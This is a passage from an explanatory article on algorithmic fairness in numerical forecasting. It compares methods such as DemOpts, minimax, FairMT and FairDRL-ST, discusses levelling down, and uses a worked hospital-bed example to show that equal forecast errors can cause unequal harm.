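| DemOpts | 0.42 | 3.597 (Hispanic) | Hispanic and White |

DemOpts comes closest to parity but is the worst model by both other standards. The sufficiency method has the smallest maximum error, but its difference from the uncorrected model is too small to matter much.

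Mittelstadt and colleagues tested a similar idea for classifiers, which they call "minimum rate constraints". They trained models on census data to predict who had a high income. Enforcing demographic parity in the usual way reduced the share of men whom the model labelled as high earners. Setting a minimum share for each group instead raised the women's share until it matched the men's, after which both rose together. For the same degree of equality, this method gave lower overall accuracy.

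This success doesn't carry over fully to numerical forecasts. A developer can always make a classifier label more people as high earners by lowering its threshold, but can't always make a forecast more accurate. No model can meet the cap if it is below a group's unavoidable error, and every model meets it if it is too high. Officials would have to set the cap by working out how much error a health department can tolerate.

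Minimax picks the model with the lowest error for the worst-served group. This avoids levelling down, where some groups lose and none gain, but it can greatly increase one group's error to reduce another's slightly. Suppose one model has errors of 3 and 1 in two groups, and another has errors of 2.9 and 2.8. Minimax picks the second model, which few people would choose because it nearly triples one group's error to reduce the other's by 0.1.

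Minimax can also permit levelling down. If the first group's error can't fall below 3, errors of 3 and 1 are no better by this standard than errors of 3 and 3. The developer needs a further rule, such as reducing the second-largest error once the largest can't fall any more.

### Can a penalty apply only to badly served groups?

Hu and colleagues designed FairMT to avoid levelling down. For numerical predictions, it takes the smallest group error as a reference and penalises only groups above it. The penalty is

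(largest group error − smallest group error)².

The penalty is the square of the largest gap between the groups' errors, so it can fall either because the badly served groups catch up, as intended, or because the forecasts get worse for the best-served group. If the errors are 3 and 1, the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4. Reducing the larger error to 2 cuts the penalty to 1, but so does raising the smaller error to 2.

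Training also rewards accuracy, which discourages larger errors, but this is equally true with ordinary penalties. A more reliable protection is to fix the reference in advance, for example at the best-served group's error before any correction. With a fixed reference of 1, errors of 3 and 2 would still have a penalty of 4, so raising the smaller error would not reduce the penalty.

FairMT didn't seem to make predictions worse overall, though none of the tests involved forecasts. In one test, it predicted how pleasant and intense the emotions on people's faces were. Compared with a method that had no fairness penalty, FairMT reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between predictions for men and women from 0.165 to 0.107, and agreement with the true ratings rose from 69.3 to 69.6 out of 100. Hu and colleagues also report that in a separate test the penalty helped disadvantaged groups without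 harming the others. But their main results include only overall accuracy and gaps between groups, not each group's error, so they don't show how often that happened.

A different approach tries to stop sensitive information from influencing the forecast. *FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) predicted demand for taxis and shared bikes in New York with a network that compresses its inputs into a short, two-part summary. Training teaches one part to reproduce a sensitive attribute of each area, such as race or income, and penalises the other part if a second network can predict the attribute from it. Zhao and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it doesn't optimise a fairness measure, though training uses the sensitive attribute.

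The method predicted taxi demand about as accurately as the best competing method, with an average error of 4.47 compared with 4.44. It also reduced the gap in demand per resident between advantaged and disadvantaged areas from 115 in the recorded data to 24 in its predictions.

The narrower gap in the forecasts is a step towards demographic parity, but it makes the groups' average signed errors less equal. If the gap is 115 in the records and 24 in the forecasts, those errors must differ by about 91 per resident. The difference was only 41 for one of the networks without a fairness component. Planners may want the narrower gap if recorded demand understates what poorer areas need, but an auditor who compared signed errors would conclude that the fairness method had made things worse.

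Removing sensitive information can also remove useful information. The lowest taxi error in these experiments, 4.36, came from a version of the network without the penalty on leaked information. In an epidemic, a county's racial mix may be associated with crowded housing or jobs that people can't do from home. A model that can't use any of this information could make worse forecasts for the counties where infections spread fastest.

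### When equal errors do unequal harm

Even if a method made errors equal by improving the worse forecasts, the remaining errors could harm one group far more than another. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that the harm a mistake does depends on how people respond to it. With rabies, missing a case is so dangerous that doctors treat the patient even after a negative test. In breast cancer screening, false alarms can lead to unnecessary surgery.

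The harm from a forecast error often depends on a threshold. Suppose two hospitals, one in Group A's county and one in Group B's, each have 50 beds and open an extra ward if the forecast for next week reaches 50 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 44 patients | 24 patients |
| Outcome | 54 patients | 34 patients |
| Error | 10 | 10 |
| Extra ward opened | No | No |
| Extra ward needed | Yes | No |
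| Patients without a bed | 4 | 0 |

The errors for Groups A and B have the same size and direction, so the group error ratio is one. But in Group A the error hides that the hospital will run out of beds, while in Group B it makes no difference.

The difference in harm holds on average, not only in one unlucky week. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The chance of more than 50 patients is about 27% in Group A, where the forecast is 44, and about 0.5% in Group B, where it is 24. Group A can expect 1.7 patients a week without a bed and Group B 0.015, a more than hundredfold difference for the same average error. To match Group B's 0.5% chance, Group A would need the standard deviation of its errors to fall from 10 to about 2.3, which is a group error ratio of 0.23 with Group B as the reference.

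The threshold also determines how much damage levelling down does. Suppose Group A had started with better forecasts, with a standard deviation of 5, and a developer raised it to 10 to match Group B's. Group A's chance of running out of beds would rise from 12% to 27%. If the developer instead raised Group B's standard deviation from 5 to 10 to match Group A's, Group B's risk would rise from almost nothing to 0.5%. The ratio would improve by the same factor in both cases, but only Group A would suffer much.

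Hospitals can guard against shortages by acting on an upper quantile instead of the central forecast. In this example, the 0.9 quantile is about 57 patients for Group A and 37 for Group B, so only Group A's hospital would open the extra ward. That would be the right decision if a shortage is much worse than an empty ward, but the ward would be unnecessary in about 73% of such weeks. Group A would pay for staff and space that Group B doesn't need, although their forecasts are equally accurate.

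Harm can differ even when the forecasts and outcomes are identical. If two counties each have a forecast of 44 patients and an outcome of 54, a hospital with 50 beds is four short, while one with 80 beds has 26 to spare. No measure that compares only forecasts with outcomes can detect this difference. An auditor would also need to know each hospital's capacity and the forecast level at which it acts. The auditor could then compare the groups by how many patients were left without a bed and how many wards were opened unnecessarily.
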